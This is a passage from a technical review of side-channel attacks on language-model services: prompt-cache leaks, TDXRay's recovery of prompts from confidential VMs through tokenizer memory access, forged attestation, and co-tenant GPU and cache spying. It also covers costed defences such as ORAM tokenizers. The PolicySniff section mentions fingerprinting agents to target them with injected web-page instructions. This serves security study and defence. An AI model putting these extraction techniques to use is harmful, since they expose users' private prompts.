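In principle, a cache also lets an attacker recover an unknown prompt, which is more alarming than confirming a guess. An attacker who knows the opening can try each possible next word, keep the one that gets the quickest reply, and continue from there. With eight unknown words and four candidates for each, this takes at most 8 × 4 = 32 guesses, compared with up to 4⁸ = 65,536 for trying whole sequences.

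*The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, first posted in 2024, demonstrated this in a simulated service. Gu and colleagues point out that the attack ran without network delays, relied on knowing which prompts were likely, cleared the cache between measurements, and still needed more than 200 measurements per token. *InputSnatch*, also from 2024, combined timing with a trained system that generates likely candidates. Both papers covered semantic caches as well as prefix caches, mostly in controlled settings. A single wrong choice ruins every later step, and Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token on the live services.

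Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, have since recovered eight consecutive words through a live intermediary, using the number of cached tokens that the service reported for billing rather than response times. With four known candidates for each word, the demonstration took 258 requests, including controls. They estimate that 2,048 candidates per word would require 98,370 requests. They found no live service where general prompt extraction worked reliably.

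### Who still shares a cache

According to their documentation, the large providers now limit cache sharing to an organisation, workspace or project. Fahey's tests in November and December 2025 support this for customers who dealt directly with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, where he detected no sharing between accounts. Groq's replies averaged 292 milliseconds for possible cache hits and 432 for misses, but the difference fell well short of Fahey's strict threshold for significance (p = 0.008). A threshold that prevents false alarms can also hide a real leak, so this timing result is weaker evidence against sharing than it looks. However, Groq's reports of cached tokens also showed no sharing.

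OpenRouter's customers had less protection because it sent their requests to providers under its own account, so each provider treated them all as one organisation. Fahey found cache sharing between OpenRouter customers at all three providers, but timing revealed it only at Fireworks. For Groq and OpenAI, the evidence was the reported count of cached tokens, which showed sharing in only 4.8% of attempts at OpenAI.

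Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of test in the summer of 2026 with four requests. Alice sends a new text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends something unrelated. Cached-token counts of 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 mean that Bob's first request used Alice's cached results. Of 28 popular model listings on OpenRouter, 12 showed sharing on at least one route, one did not, 11 were inconclusive and four were not tested. On a tested route, the sharing stopped when each customer supplied a separate provider key. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter cannot easily arrange this for every customer, because Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces and OpenAI does not let customers create extra organisations themselves.

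In laboratory tests, a cache hit has also shortened the wait for other requests in the queue, which would give an attacker another way to detect the hit. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, looked for this effect on the live services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sent a very long or very short prompt and timed unrelated requests just before and after it. The prompt's length could be inferred well from its own reply time, but it had no effect on the neighbouring requests beyond measurement noise. A very long prompt creates more work than a cache hit usually saves, so this result is good evidence that the queue leaks little on the routes they tested.

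### What the remedies cost

Gu and colleagues expected separate caches for each user to preserve most of the benefit of caching, since strangers rarely send the same long text. AI agents have made this less true, because their requests start with thousands of tokens of identical instructions. The measured performance loss from separating caches therefore depends heavily on how much text customers' requests share.

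| Remedy | Kind of evidence | Cost compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each account | Open-source servers (Sun and Xiao) | 5.5% less throughput when accounts mostly repeat their own text, 19.8% less when they share documents |
| Separate cache for each customer of an intermediary | Calculation from 5,713 requests with agent instructions added (Sun and colleagues) | 2.29 to 3.14 times the token cost |
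| Sharing only verified public instructions | Same calculation | 1.7% to 2.5% higher token cost |
| Shared cache with the time saved hidden | Open-source servers (Sun and Xiao) | 1.6% to 2.3% less throughput, and a median wait 0.28 seconds longer for hits |

Sharing only public instructions seems like a good tradeoff, but the operator has to identify them correctly. Any private detail in text marked as public would go into the shared cache.

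A provider can hide the time saved by using the cached results but delaying the reply until it would have been ready without them. The provider still saves computing work, but the customer loses the faster reply. Estimating how long the skipped work would have taken is difficult. A large service also tends to send a request to whichever machine has already cached its opening, so the software must work out where the request would otherwise have gone and how long the queue was there. When Sun and Xiao left out this step, their timing attack worked again.

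With the full defence, the attack's estimated advantage was at most 0.07, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. An attacker with an advantage of 0.07 is right 53.5% of the time, compared with 99% at 0.98, the highest advantage without protection. The test was less sensitive for the longest prompts, where an advantage of about 0.2 could have gone unnoticed. The trials used a small Llama model on up to eight graphics processors. For a cluster of 4,096 processors, Sun and Xiao estimate that the defence would keep only 85% to 86% of the throughput of full sharing.

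Other designs intervene only in some cases. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) isolates prefixes selectively, and *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) disguises the timing once a pattern of probing appears. Sun and Xiao object that both let the first probe of each prefix through. This objection is serious because the first probe is the informative one, and later probes mostly detect the attacker's own text.

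For speculative decoding, Wei and colleagues tested sending the tokens from 20 rounds together. The attack's accuracy on the 50 questions fell from 65% to 9.2% for LADE and from 49.2% to 11.2% for BiLD, but only from 100% to 52% for REST. At 40 milliseconds per round, the user would see new text every 0.8 seconds. Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to chance but multiplied the amount of text data by 230.

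They also suggest releasing tokens at a steady pace and carrying any surplus over to later rounds, but they did not build this or measure its overhead. A pace slow enough for the hardest text would give up much of the two- to fivefold speedup that speculative decoding typically provides. At a faster pace, the server would run out of tokens in difficult passages, and the pauses would again show where those passages were.

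## Experiments in which the host spies on a confidential virtual machine

A cloud operator can recover a user's prompt by watching which parts of a confidential virtual machine's memory an AI service uses, without reading that memory. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) demonstrated this on Intel's TDX hardware. The attack observed each prompt once and recovered text that was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The experiments used a small laboratory system, but the leak comes from tokenization, which almost every language model needs. Software can close the leak, but two research groups describe the overhead very differently.

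### How confidential inference works

A confidential AI service has to protect a prompt both on the main processor, where software first splits it into tokens, and on the chip that then runs the model, usually a graphics processor (GPU). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA combines a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with a protected GPU.

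When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver establishes a secret key with the GPU's firmware. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a staging area of ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in a region of its own memory that the host cannot access. Results return the same way, so anyone who taps the connection to the GPU sees only encrypted data. One virtual machine can use several GPUs, but in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the links between GPUs carry unencrypted data. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links too.

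Attestation has to cover both the processor and the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that audited prompt caches, traced NVIDIA's part of the procedure on the H100. Each GPU has its own secret key, built in at the factory, which it uses to sign a report of 64 records. Each record contains a hash, a short number computed from the contents of a component such as a piece of firmware. Software in the virtual machine checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's published values. The processor supplies a similar signed report about the virtual machine.

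These checks do not detect a host observing from outside. TDXRay leaves the virtual machine's software unchanged, so an attacked machine would still pass them.

Hornetz and colleagues list several companies that use or offer this kind of protection. Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp, Google has moved some generative AI into TEEs, and Microsoft's Azure rents out confidential virtual machines with H100s. Anthropic has developed software for loading models securely into such machines. Hornetz and colleagues notified these companies, along with Intel, Apple and OpenAI, in November 2025. They did not test the attack on any company's production system.

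### What the host still controls

The host schedules a confidential virtual machine and chooses which physical memory the machine gets. The machine's data also passes through the same processor caches as the host's. These caches are small, fast stores of recently used data, divided into 64-byte lines. The host manages memory in larger units called pages, usually of 4,096 bytes.

On some other TEEs, a host can make a page inaccessible and wait for the protected program to touch it. Intel tried to prevent this in TDX by having its own trusted software control the relevant settings. However, the host can still use that software to block a page temporarily, because cloud operators need this function to move a running virtual machine to another computer. When the virtual machine touches a blocked page, the processor pauses it and reports the page to the host. By keeping all but one of the relevant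 pages blocked, the host can therefore record the order in which the program uses them.

The host finds the exact cache line by trying to read the protected memory. It gets only zeros, but the read takes longer if the virtual machine has recently used that line. Hornetz and colleagues also found signals that do not require precise timing. They tested the accuracy of all these signals on an old version of the AES cipher that is known to leak. The two cleanest signals gave the right result in all 1,000 trials. The test recovered only part of the key's first byte, although the paper's abstract describes it as recovering the secret key.

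An earlier attack, *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), ran the protected program one instruction at a time. Intel had strengthened TDX against this, but the researchers learned to predict the defence and controlled single steps with more than 99.99% accuracy. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, and a user would notice the delay. TDXRay lets the program run normally between page accesses, so it is fast enough to use on a live prompt.

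### From memory addresses to text

A tokenizer has a table of every string that counts as a token, each with its number. To look up a string, the program computes a hash, which selects one of many short lists, and then goes through that list until it finds the string. The table stays in place while the program is running, so each token's entry has a fixed address. An observer who has worked out which address belongs to which token can translate a sequence of addresses into a sequence of strings. The observer needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and customised models usually keep the vocabulary of the public model they came from.

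The tokenizer also builds its tokens in a predictable way. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, always choosing the pair that ranks highest in a fixed set of rules. In a trace that Hornetz and colleagues published, Gemma 3's tokenizer looked up six strings for the word "user":

us, se, er, ser, user, user

The first three lookups are the pairs of neighbouring letters, which already spell out the word. The lookup of "ser" shows that the tokenizer joined "e" and "r" first, because joining either of the other pairs would have made it look up "use". It then joined "s" to "er" and "u" to "ser", and the last lookup fetched the number of the finished token. The same word always produces the same sequence of lookups, so an observer can work out the text from the addresses.

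The raw output mixes correct and incorrect fragments. If a string is not in the table, the program reads to the end of the list, and the observer may mistake the last entry for a match. The observer also cannot always tell which token was read, because a page of Llama 3.2's table holds about 59 tokens and even a single cache line can overlap more than one entry. However, the final lookups usually go through the prompt's tokens in order, which leaves a readable copy of the prompt among the fragments.

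This is much more direct than reconstructing text from network traffic, because the host can identify most of the words and not only the token lengths.

### What TDXRay recovered

Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 single-sentence questions from a public reading-comprehension dataset. They measured similarity as

1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. In a second test, they used 500 fictional customer profiles and counted a detail as recovered only if it appeared exactly in the raw output.

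| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions less than 50% similar | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The profile test is stronger evidence than the similarity scores. For the questions, the researchers used GPT-5 nano to extract the prompt from the raw output. The dataset dates from 2016, so the model may have been trained on the questions and corrected some errors from memory. The researchers did not use the model in the profile test, and it could not have corrected randomly generated card numbers this way. The profile test also shows whether an observer recovers names and numbers correctly. Longer details such as home addresses were harder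 to recover exactly, often because of trivial errors like "Rosewood Ave/" for "Rosewood Ave."

The host must first find where the tokens are in memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours using the attacker's own prompts, and the result stayed valid until the program restarted. Once the host had this information, tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 milliseconds for Gemma, which a user would hardly notice.

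Hornetz and colleagues tested a much simpler system than a commercial service. They ran one-billion-parameter models with llama.cpp, an open-source program, on a virtual machine with a single processor core. A large service tokenizes many users' prompts at once on many cores, so the traces could overlap, and the paper does not show how well the attack would separate them.

The test system also had no GPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that a protected GPU would not stop the attack, which is convincing because tokenization normally happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. They expect answers to leak too, since the program uses another table to turn token numbers back into text, but they did not try to recover any. The signals they used are specific to Intel, though the SNPeek toolkit had already measured leakage from AMD's confidential virtual machines.

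### Whose problem is it?

Intel replied in April 2026 with a notice, *TDXRay* (2026), which attributes the leak to software whose memory accesses depend on secret data. Intel writes that this type of attack "can be mitigated in software inside the TEE" if developers follow its guidance. Its *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) tells programmers to keep memory access patterns the same whatever the secret input.

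Intel is right that this would stop the attack, but the advice is hard to follow for a tokenizer. In its 2019 document, Intel names cryptographic keys and passwords as the most common targets and recommends that most programmers use libraries that experts have already made safe. Such libraries exist for encryption, but common tokenizers, including llama.cpp's, use ordinary tables. Following the advice would therefore mean changing the tokenizer, whereas a main attraction of confidential computing is that customers can move their software into it without rewriting it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as NVIDIA's goal for its GPUs.

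Hornetz and colleagues want Intel to change the hardware and its supporting software. Intel could let TDX customers switch off page blocking, which many virtual machines never need. It could also keep the host's reads separate from the virtual machine's data in the caches, so that one no longer affects the timing of the other. The researchers have tested neither idea, partly because they cannot modify Intel's chips. In the meantime, software in the virtual machine could check for an unusual number of interruptions, which might reveal an attack in progress.

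Making the tokenizer safe does not protect the other programs an AI agent may use, such as those that search a customer's documents or look up records in a database. These programs could leak in the same way, which is a strong argument for changing the hardware. For services that already run on TDX, however, new software is the only remedy available soon.

### Hiding which entry a program reads

A program could hide its lookups by reading the whole table every time, but Llama 3.2's table has more than 128,000 entries. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides lookups with less reading. It stores the entries in a secret random order and reads each position at most once before reshuffling them.

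Suppose a program looks up "the", "cat" and then "the" again.

| Entry wanted | What the program does | Position the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| the | Reads the entry and keeps a copy in a small store, the stash | 61,204 |
| cat | Reads the entry and keeps a copy in the stash | 8,310 |
| the | Finds the copy in the stash and reads an unused dummy entry | 97,455 |

The program searches the whole stash on every lookup, so the host cannot tell whether the wanted entry was there. The host sees three unrelated positions and cannot tell that two of the lookups were for the same word. When the stash is full, the program reshuffles the table and starts again.

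This version is called square-root ORAM because the stash traditionally holds √N items for a table of N entries. Its lookups take little work, but reshuffling takes time proportional to N log² N and happens all at once. Tree-based ORAM avoids these long interruptions by moving a few entries after every lookup. However, each lookup has to read a whole path through a tree, and the program needs further lookups to find which path to read.

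### Two papers on what it costs

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz and colleagues tested a tree-based design and found that it made lookups 53 to 369 times slower, but they call the overhead acceptable. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same figures but wrongly reports that *TDXRay* found the approach impractical. *OTRO*'s own tuned tree-based version made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower.

The two papers measure different things, so the drop from 53 to 19.3 is not a measure of improvement.

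| | Hornetz and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they timed | Converting tokens to their numbers | The whole tokenizer |
| Unprotected version | A standard C++ table | The HuggingFace tokenizer |
| Hardware | Desktop processor | Server with Intel TDX and an H100 |
| Slowdown | 53 to 369 times | 19.3 times |

A complete tokenizer does other work that ORAM does not slow down, which lowers the slowdown ratio. It also makes many more lookups, which Lee and colleagues counted at about 15 to 20 per token, including those needed to decide which pieces to join. A test of the final conversion alone can therefore understate the delay in seconds even though its ratio is higher.

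Hornetz and colleagues base their judgement on absolute time. A protected lookup still takes only microseconds, so for a short prompt the model accounts for most of the wait. They acknowledge that long prompts would need a more efficient method. Lee and colleagues tested prompts of 2,000 to 100,000 words and found that the first token took 3.1 times as long to arrive on average, and up to 5.1 times. The two groups therefore disagree less about the slowdown than Lee and colleagues' summary implies.

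The figure of 3.1 probably does not come from the version that was 19.3 times slower. Lee and colleagues put tokenization at 3–10% of the normal wait. Even at 10%, making it 19.3 times slower would multiply the wait by only about 2.8 (0.9 + 0.1 × 19.3). The figure may instead come from a slower version they also tested, which copies TDXRay's defence more closely and reads two tree paths per lookup instead of one.

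### Spare copies of the table

OTRO, Lee and colleagues' own design, can keep several copies of a tokenizer's table, each in its own secret order, because the table never changes. When one copy needs reshuffling, the tokenizer switches to another while OTRO reshuffles the first in the background. OTRO also divides long prompts into chunks so that the GPU can work on one chunk while the processor tokenizes the next.

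The method works only if the server can reshuffle copies as fast as the tokenizer uses them up. With Llama 3.1 8B, the GPU can take in about 25,000 tokens a second, and each token needs 15.5 lookups, which makes about 388,000 lookups a second. One copy can serve 16,000 lookups, so the tokenizer uses up 24.2 copies a second.

| Model | Copies used up per second | Copies reshuffled per second |
|---|---|---|
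| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.6 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.1 | 13.6 |

Gemma 3 12B also fails this condition by Lee and colleagues' own figures, although they report that only Gemma 3 4B does. Its reserve of 40 copies would shrink by a net three a second, so it could last about 13 seconds. That is long enough for any single prompt in their tests, but a continuous stream of long prompts might use up the reserve. They tested sustained load only with Llama.

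The claim of near-zero delay holds for long prompts on three of the four models. At 2,000 words, the wait for the first token was still 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as without protection, though only about a quarter of a second. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2.4% to 4.1% faster than the unprotected system, which was possible because OTRO processes prompts in chunks and the unprotected system did not. An unprotected system could use chunks too, so the comparison somewhat understates the delay that protection adds. On the fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, OTRO was always slower, and beyond 16,000 words the wait was still 1.4 to 1.9 times as long.

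For Llama under heavy load, OTRO's throughput was within 2% of the unprotected system's. At lighter loads, the slowest 1% of requests waited 13% to 28% longer for their first token. The copies of the table take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory, a modest amount on a large AI server.

### What OTRO leaves visible

OTRO does not hide the length of a prompt. To estimate how much this reveals, Lee and colleagues considered an observer who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 in a public collection. Identifying the prompt takes log₂(20,000) = 14.29 bits of information, and its length in bytes provides 8.75 bits on average. The remaining uncertainty of 5.54 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 47 equally likely prompts.

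The number of lookups also leaks information, because prompts of the same length can need different numbers of joins. Without further protection, this count would narrow the candidates to about three prompts. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups to round the count up, which removes almost all of this leakage. Real users can write anything, so an observer would rarely have a complete list of possible prompts. Someone watching the network can often estimate a prompt's length anyway.

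OTRO protects the tables but not the working area where the tokenizer joins the pieces of each word. Lee and colleagues write that accesses to this area could reveal at most a word's length and its number of tokens. They say the prompt's length already gives these away, but the total length doesn't reveal the length of each word. A list of word lengths would resemble the token lengths from which Weiss and colleagues reconstructed chatbot answers, so this leak may deserve more attention than Lee and colleagues give it. Nobody has shown that a host can measure word lengths this way, and the area's small size may make it difficult.

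### Forging the attestation

Someone with physical access to a server can attack attestation. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise TEE.fail, an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They built a device for less than $1,000 that records the encrypted data travelling between a processor and its memory. Earlier estimates for such equipment were about $170,000.

The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always has the same encrypted form. An observer can't decrypt the data directly but can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues watched a fully updated Intel machine sign a report and extracted the secret key it uses for attestation. They could then sign false reports for software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in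 another computer.

A host with such a key does not need TDXRay, because it can persuade users that an ordinary machine is confidential and then read their prompts directly. The attacker needs physical access to only one genuine machine, which could be their own, because the stolen key can sign reports for other machines. The risk is greatest in networks that let anyone contribute a server, including the blockchain services that Chuang and colleagues attacked.

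Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. Users can instead accept only processors known to be in secure data centres. Some services are introducing such checks because attestation alone does not identify a machine's operator.

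### Side channels of protected GPUs

Much less is known about what a host can learn from a protected GPU. NVIDIA has removed some obvious sources of information. In confidential mode, the GPU turns off its performance counters, which record how heavily programs use different parts of the chip, and blocks most access to its control settings. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16-megabyte control area from the host, 99.78% of the positions returned zero. Another 1,042 returned some other value, and NVIDIA has not published what most of these control settings do.

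Gu and colleagues also examined the messages between the GPU and its driver. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, so the host can see when commands are issued and when they finish. For one kind of memory transfer, the duration also depends on the amount of data. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. These signals reveal activity and size rather than the text of a prompt, but other evidence on AI traffic suggests that both can be informative.

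The study's largest gap concerns CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which most AI programs use the GPU. Much of CUDA is closed-source, and Gu and colleagues marked both the secrecy and the integrity of its data transfers as unknown. They also tested only one GPU at a time, but the largest models need several.

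## Experiments by other tenants of the same processors and links

In laboratory experiments, another tenant of the same computer can recover much of a language model's text, but only if it shares a lot with the victim, such as a processor core, a GPU or a copy of the model file in memory. A tenant that shares only main memory or the links between chips learns less, such as what kind of program is running or how long an answer is. Unlike the host in the TDXRay attack, a tenant cannot pause the victim's program or control its memory, so it must infer everything from small changes in the speed of its own programs.

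### How a neighbour slows a program down

Contention is the slowdown that two programs cause each other by using the same component. In one of the experiments below, a program took 845 nanoseconds to read its own data from main memory when its neighbour was idle, and 336 nanoseconds longer when it was busy. Such a delay reveals a victim's text only if that text determines which part of the component the victim uses.

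Processor caches can provide this finer detail, and attackers read them in two ways. If attacker and victim share memory, the attacker removes a line of it from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A quick read means the victim has used that line since. Such sharing is common because operating systems usually keep one copy of a library that several programs use. Without shared memory, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks whether the data are still there. A slow read means the victim has displaced them, but so many addresses compete for each part of the cache that the attacker cannot tell which one the victim used.

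### Rebuilding text from processor caches

In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) monitored reads from a model's embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model reads a token's row whenever it processes that token. It also processes each token it generates, so these reads reveal the answer as well as the prompt.

With llama.cpp, the recovered answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals and the recovered prompts 82.7%, based on how many characters would need correcting. Prompts are harder to recover because the model processes their tokens in parallel, which scrambles the order of the cache hits. An attacker cannot tell "Alice owes Bob" from "Bob owes Alice" from the hits alone. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to clean up the answer, using the regular timing of its tokens to discard false hits, and another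 to put the prompt's words in order, using the answer as context.

This attack never queries the victim's model, but it needs a spy program on the same machine, a shared copy of the model file in memory, and a set-up in which the main processor, not the GPU, looks up the embedding rows. Gao and colleagues describe that set-up as the default in mainstream software for running models locally. *Detokenization Leaks* disputes this, stating that the embedding table stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there, as it often does. The attack's reach therefore depends on the software and the size of the model.

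Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, watched the same kind of table and recovered 80% to 90% of an API key, a password-like string that gives a program access to a service, but at most 40% of ordinary English text. The spy has to check the rows one at a time, and the model's heavy computation may push a row out of the cache before the spy reaches it. A key uses few different tokens, so the spy can watch all of them, but English uses thousands. Even 90% of a key may not be enough to use it. If each missing character could be any letter or digit, a 40-character key with four missing leaves about 15 million possibilities, and one with eight missing leaves about 200 trillion.

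Hornetz and colleagues expected software to leak information when it turns token numbers back into text, and *Detokenization Leaks* demonstrates this leak on ordinary computers. The attacker shares only the tokenizer's code with the victim and uses it to detect when the next token is about to appear. The attacker then checks the processor core's smallest cache, which has 64 distinguishable parts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 500 fall into each part, and a single observation identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups by cache pattern and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text.

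| Attack | What the attacker shares with the victim | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The model file in memory | Embedding lookups on the main processor |
| Adiletta and Sunar | The processor and the memory pages that hold the embedding table | Probably a feature that lets processor and GPU use the same memory |
| *Detokenization Leaks* | A processor core and the tokenizer's code | At least 250 or so test queries to the victim's running model |

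In controlled tests of the last attack, GPT-4.1 mini judged 57% to 87% of the reconstructed general-knowledge answers equivalent in meaning to the originals. For these tests, the researchers recorded cache timings for each token separately, then arranged them to match existing texts. On a live agent, OpenClaw, the success rate for opening passages was 30%, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test. On a newer Intel processor it was 32% to 38%, depending on the model.

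The judge was also lenient. It accepted a reconstruction that changed "weight loss strategies" to "weight loss surgery". Another accepted reconstruction replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with cyanobacteria and fungi, so someone spying on a patient would have learned nothing from it.

### Which parts of a prompt the model consults

Many systems for long documents use sparse attention to reduce computation. For each new token, the model selects the earlier tokens that seem most relevant and reads the stored results for only those, instead of comparing the new token with every earlier one. The selection depends on the text, so the memory accesses do too.

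*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) attacks a service that begins every request with the same public instructions. In a healthcare example with about 2,000 tokens of instructions, the model read different parts of them for a question about asthma than for an otherwise identical question about obesity. A spy program on the same GPU can detect which pages of memory the model reads, though not what they contain. While the model processes the question, the program measures how strongly reads of each page displace its own data from the GPU's cache. While the model writes the answer, the program checks at each step which pages the GPU has recently looked up. Because a page covers many tokens, software estimates which tokens the model used, and a classifier then predicts an attribute of the question or the next token of the answer.

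On average, the classifier correctly identified 90.9% of the attributes and 87.3% of the answer tokens across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three kinds of sparse attention, and medical, financial and legal questions. The attribute average combines tasks of very different difficulty.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance if equally common | Accuracy across models and kinds of sparse attention |
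|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 60 | 1.7% | 80.5–98.8% |
| Entity in a financial question | 70 | 1.4% | 80.3–94.8% |
| Blood group | 8 | 12.5% | 55.2–99.8% |
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 90.6–100% |

The results for illnesses are impressive, but the medical questions were easier to classify by illness than real ones. Chen and colleagues produced them by filling templates with values from a table of patients, so questions about the same illness were probably more alike than real patients' questions would be.

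To recover answers, the classifier chose from a fixed list of tokens that had appeared in its training examples, so it could not recover a name missing from the list. Chen and colleagues leave the question of how much of the 87.3% comes from the shorter list to supplementary experiments. Training on answers took 13 to 20 hours of computing per model. The attacker either ran its own copy of the model or sent questions to the victim's service while spying on it. The victim also had to keep its stored instructions in the same place in memory between requests. A busy service often processes several users' requests together, which would mix their memory accesses, and the main experiments do not cover that case. The spying would be hard to notice, because it slowed the victim by less than 8%.

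### Which rule an agent follows

Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySniff*, used a shared GPU to find out whether an agent was set to ask the user before a consequential action, such as deleting files, or to act first. An attacker could use this to choose which agents to target with malicious instructions hidden in a web page, although Fu and colleagues did not test whether it would make such attacks more successful.

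The agent ran on a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The setting is part of the agent's instructions, so it slightly changes which experts the model uses for the same task. The serving software ran each chosen expert as a separate job, so the choice of experts affected the total time. In one trial, tasks finished 83 milliseconds faster on average under the ask-first setting. The spy measured how long each task took by repeatedly timing a tiny job of its own, which slowed down whenever the agent was using the GPU. It compared each duration with recordings of the same task under both settings.

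In the main test, balanced accuracy was 94.2% on tasks the user had not approved, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all test conditions, it was 88.8% on tasks where both settings led to the same decision, so the timing reveals the rule even when the agent's behaviour does not.

In this experiment, the attacker had to recognise two known texts under very favourable conditions. The two rules had the same length, and the attacker knew their wording, the task and the order of the requests. The agent handled one request at a time, and nobody else used its part of the GPU. A real agent's instructions usually contain other text that an outsider does not know, so the attacker's reference recordings might no longer match. A separate comparison of measurement rates showed that the attack was also conspicuous.

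| Pause between the spy's measurements | Balanced accuracy | Agent's median time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No spying | None | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 milliseconds | 62.5% | 3.8 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 93.8% | 7.5 seconds |
| No pause | 95.8% | 11.8 seconds |

An operator would probably investigate an agent that suddenly took three times as long. At the rate that slowed the agent by only half, the spy's results were little better than chance.

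### The kind of program on the other end of a link

When a job runs on several GPUs, they exchange data over fast links. In training, each GPU typically works on its own share of the examples, and then all of them combine their corrections to the model's weights. The amount of data they exchange depends on the number of weights, and the timing depends on how long each round of computation takes. Link traffic can therefore reveal the size and kind of a job even if it contains nothing readable about the job's data.

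*NVBleed* (2025), by Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, a different team from NetEcho's, tested this on NVIDIA's NVLink. The spy program timed small transfers that it sent over a link the victim was also using. It could also read the GPU's performance counters, which recorded the link's total traffic from all users. The victim ran one of 18 applications, of which eight were molecular simulations and ten were training runs of small neural networks. The table gives the best F1 score on each machine.

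| Machine | GPUs used by the victim | Timing alone | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud server | 2 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Google Cloud server | 8 | 73.4% | 85.4% |
| NVIDIA DGX-1 | 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| NVIDIA DGX-1 | 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% |

The counters added little to the headline score of 97.8%. The test set had 180 recordings, ten of each application, and the published recall figures imply four errors with the counters and six without. The counters made a much larger difference with eight GPUs.

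All 18 applications were among the classifier's known classes, and none of the ten networks was a language model. The experiment shows that a spy can recognise known programs from their traffic, but not that an outsider could identify an unknown training run. Link traffic can also reveal something about the data a program processes, if the data affect the traffic. In another test, the spy identified which of 50 cartoon characters a graphics program was drawing, with an F1 score of 91.6%.

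### Two GPUs that share only main memory

Tenants on separate GPUs without a link between them may still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on one GPU that timed reads of its own data in that memory while another GPU wrote to the same memory.

The delay depended on how widely the victim's writes were spread. At 4 gigabytes a second, writes over a large region added about 80 nanoseconds to each read, while the same amount of data written repeatedly to a small region added none. This is probably because the server has to translate the address of each new page, and the extra lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The delay disappeared when Song and colleagues switched address translation off and returned when they switched it back on.

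They then used this delay to measure how long a language model spent writing each answer. The estimated lengths had a rank correlation of up to 0.99 with the true ones, where 1 means the method ranks all the answers correctly by length. This figure applies only when the software correctly separates one answer from the next, which it did in six of nine trials with the larger models. The researchers also set the answer lengths themselves in the tests that gave this result. When the model could stop by itself, up to a cap of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

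An attacker could sometimes tell from the length of an answer that the model had refused a request. On a small Qwen model that gave short refusals, balanced accuracy in detecting refusals reached 95.5%. Mistral-7B refused only two of 22 requests that should have prompted a refusal and answered the rest at full length, so the duration revealed nothing. The attacker cannot read the request, but learning that another tenant has asked for something forbidden could still do harm.

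The channel works only if the victim keeps writing to main memory at more than about 2 gigabytes a second. Models do this when they are too large for their GPU and part of them has to stay in main memory. One such victim produced about three tokens a second, slower than most people read. When Song and colleagues tested vLLM with a common add-on that stores intermediate results in main memory, detection was no better than guessing in all four configurations, because the writes came in short bursts and their average rate was too low. The method also failed when requests were a second or less apart, which is normal for a popular service.

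### How closely the experiments resemble a cloud

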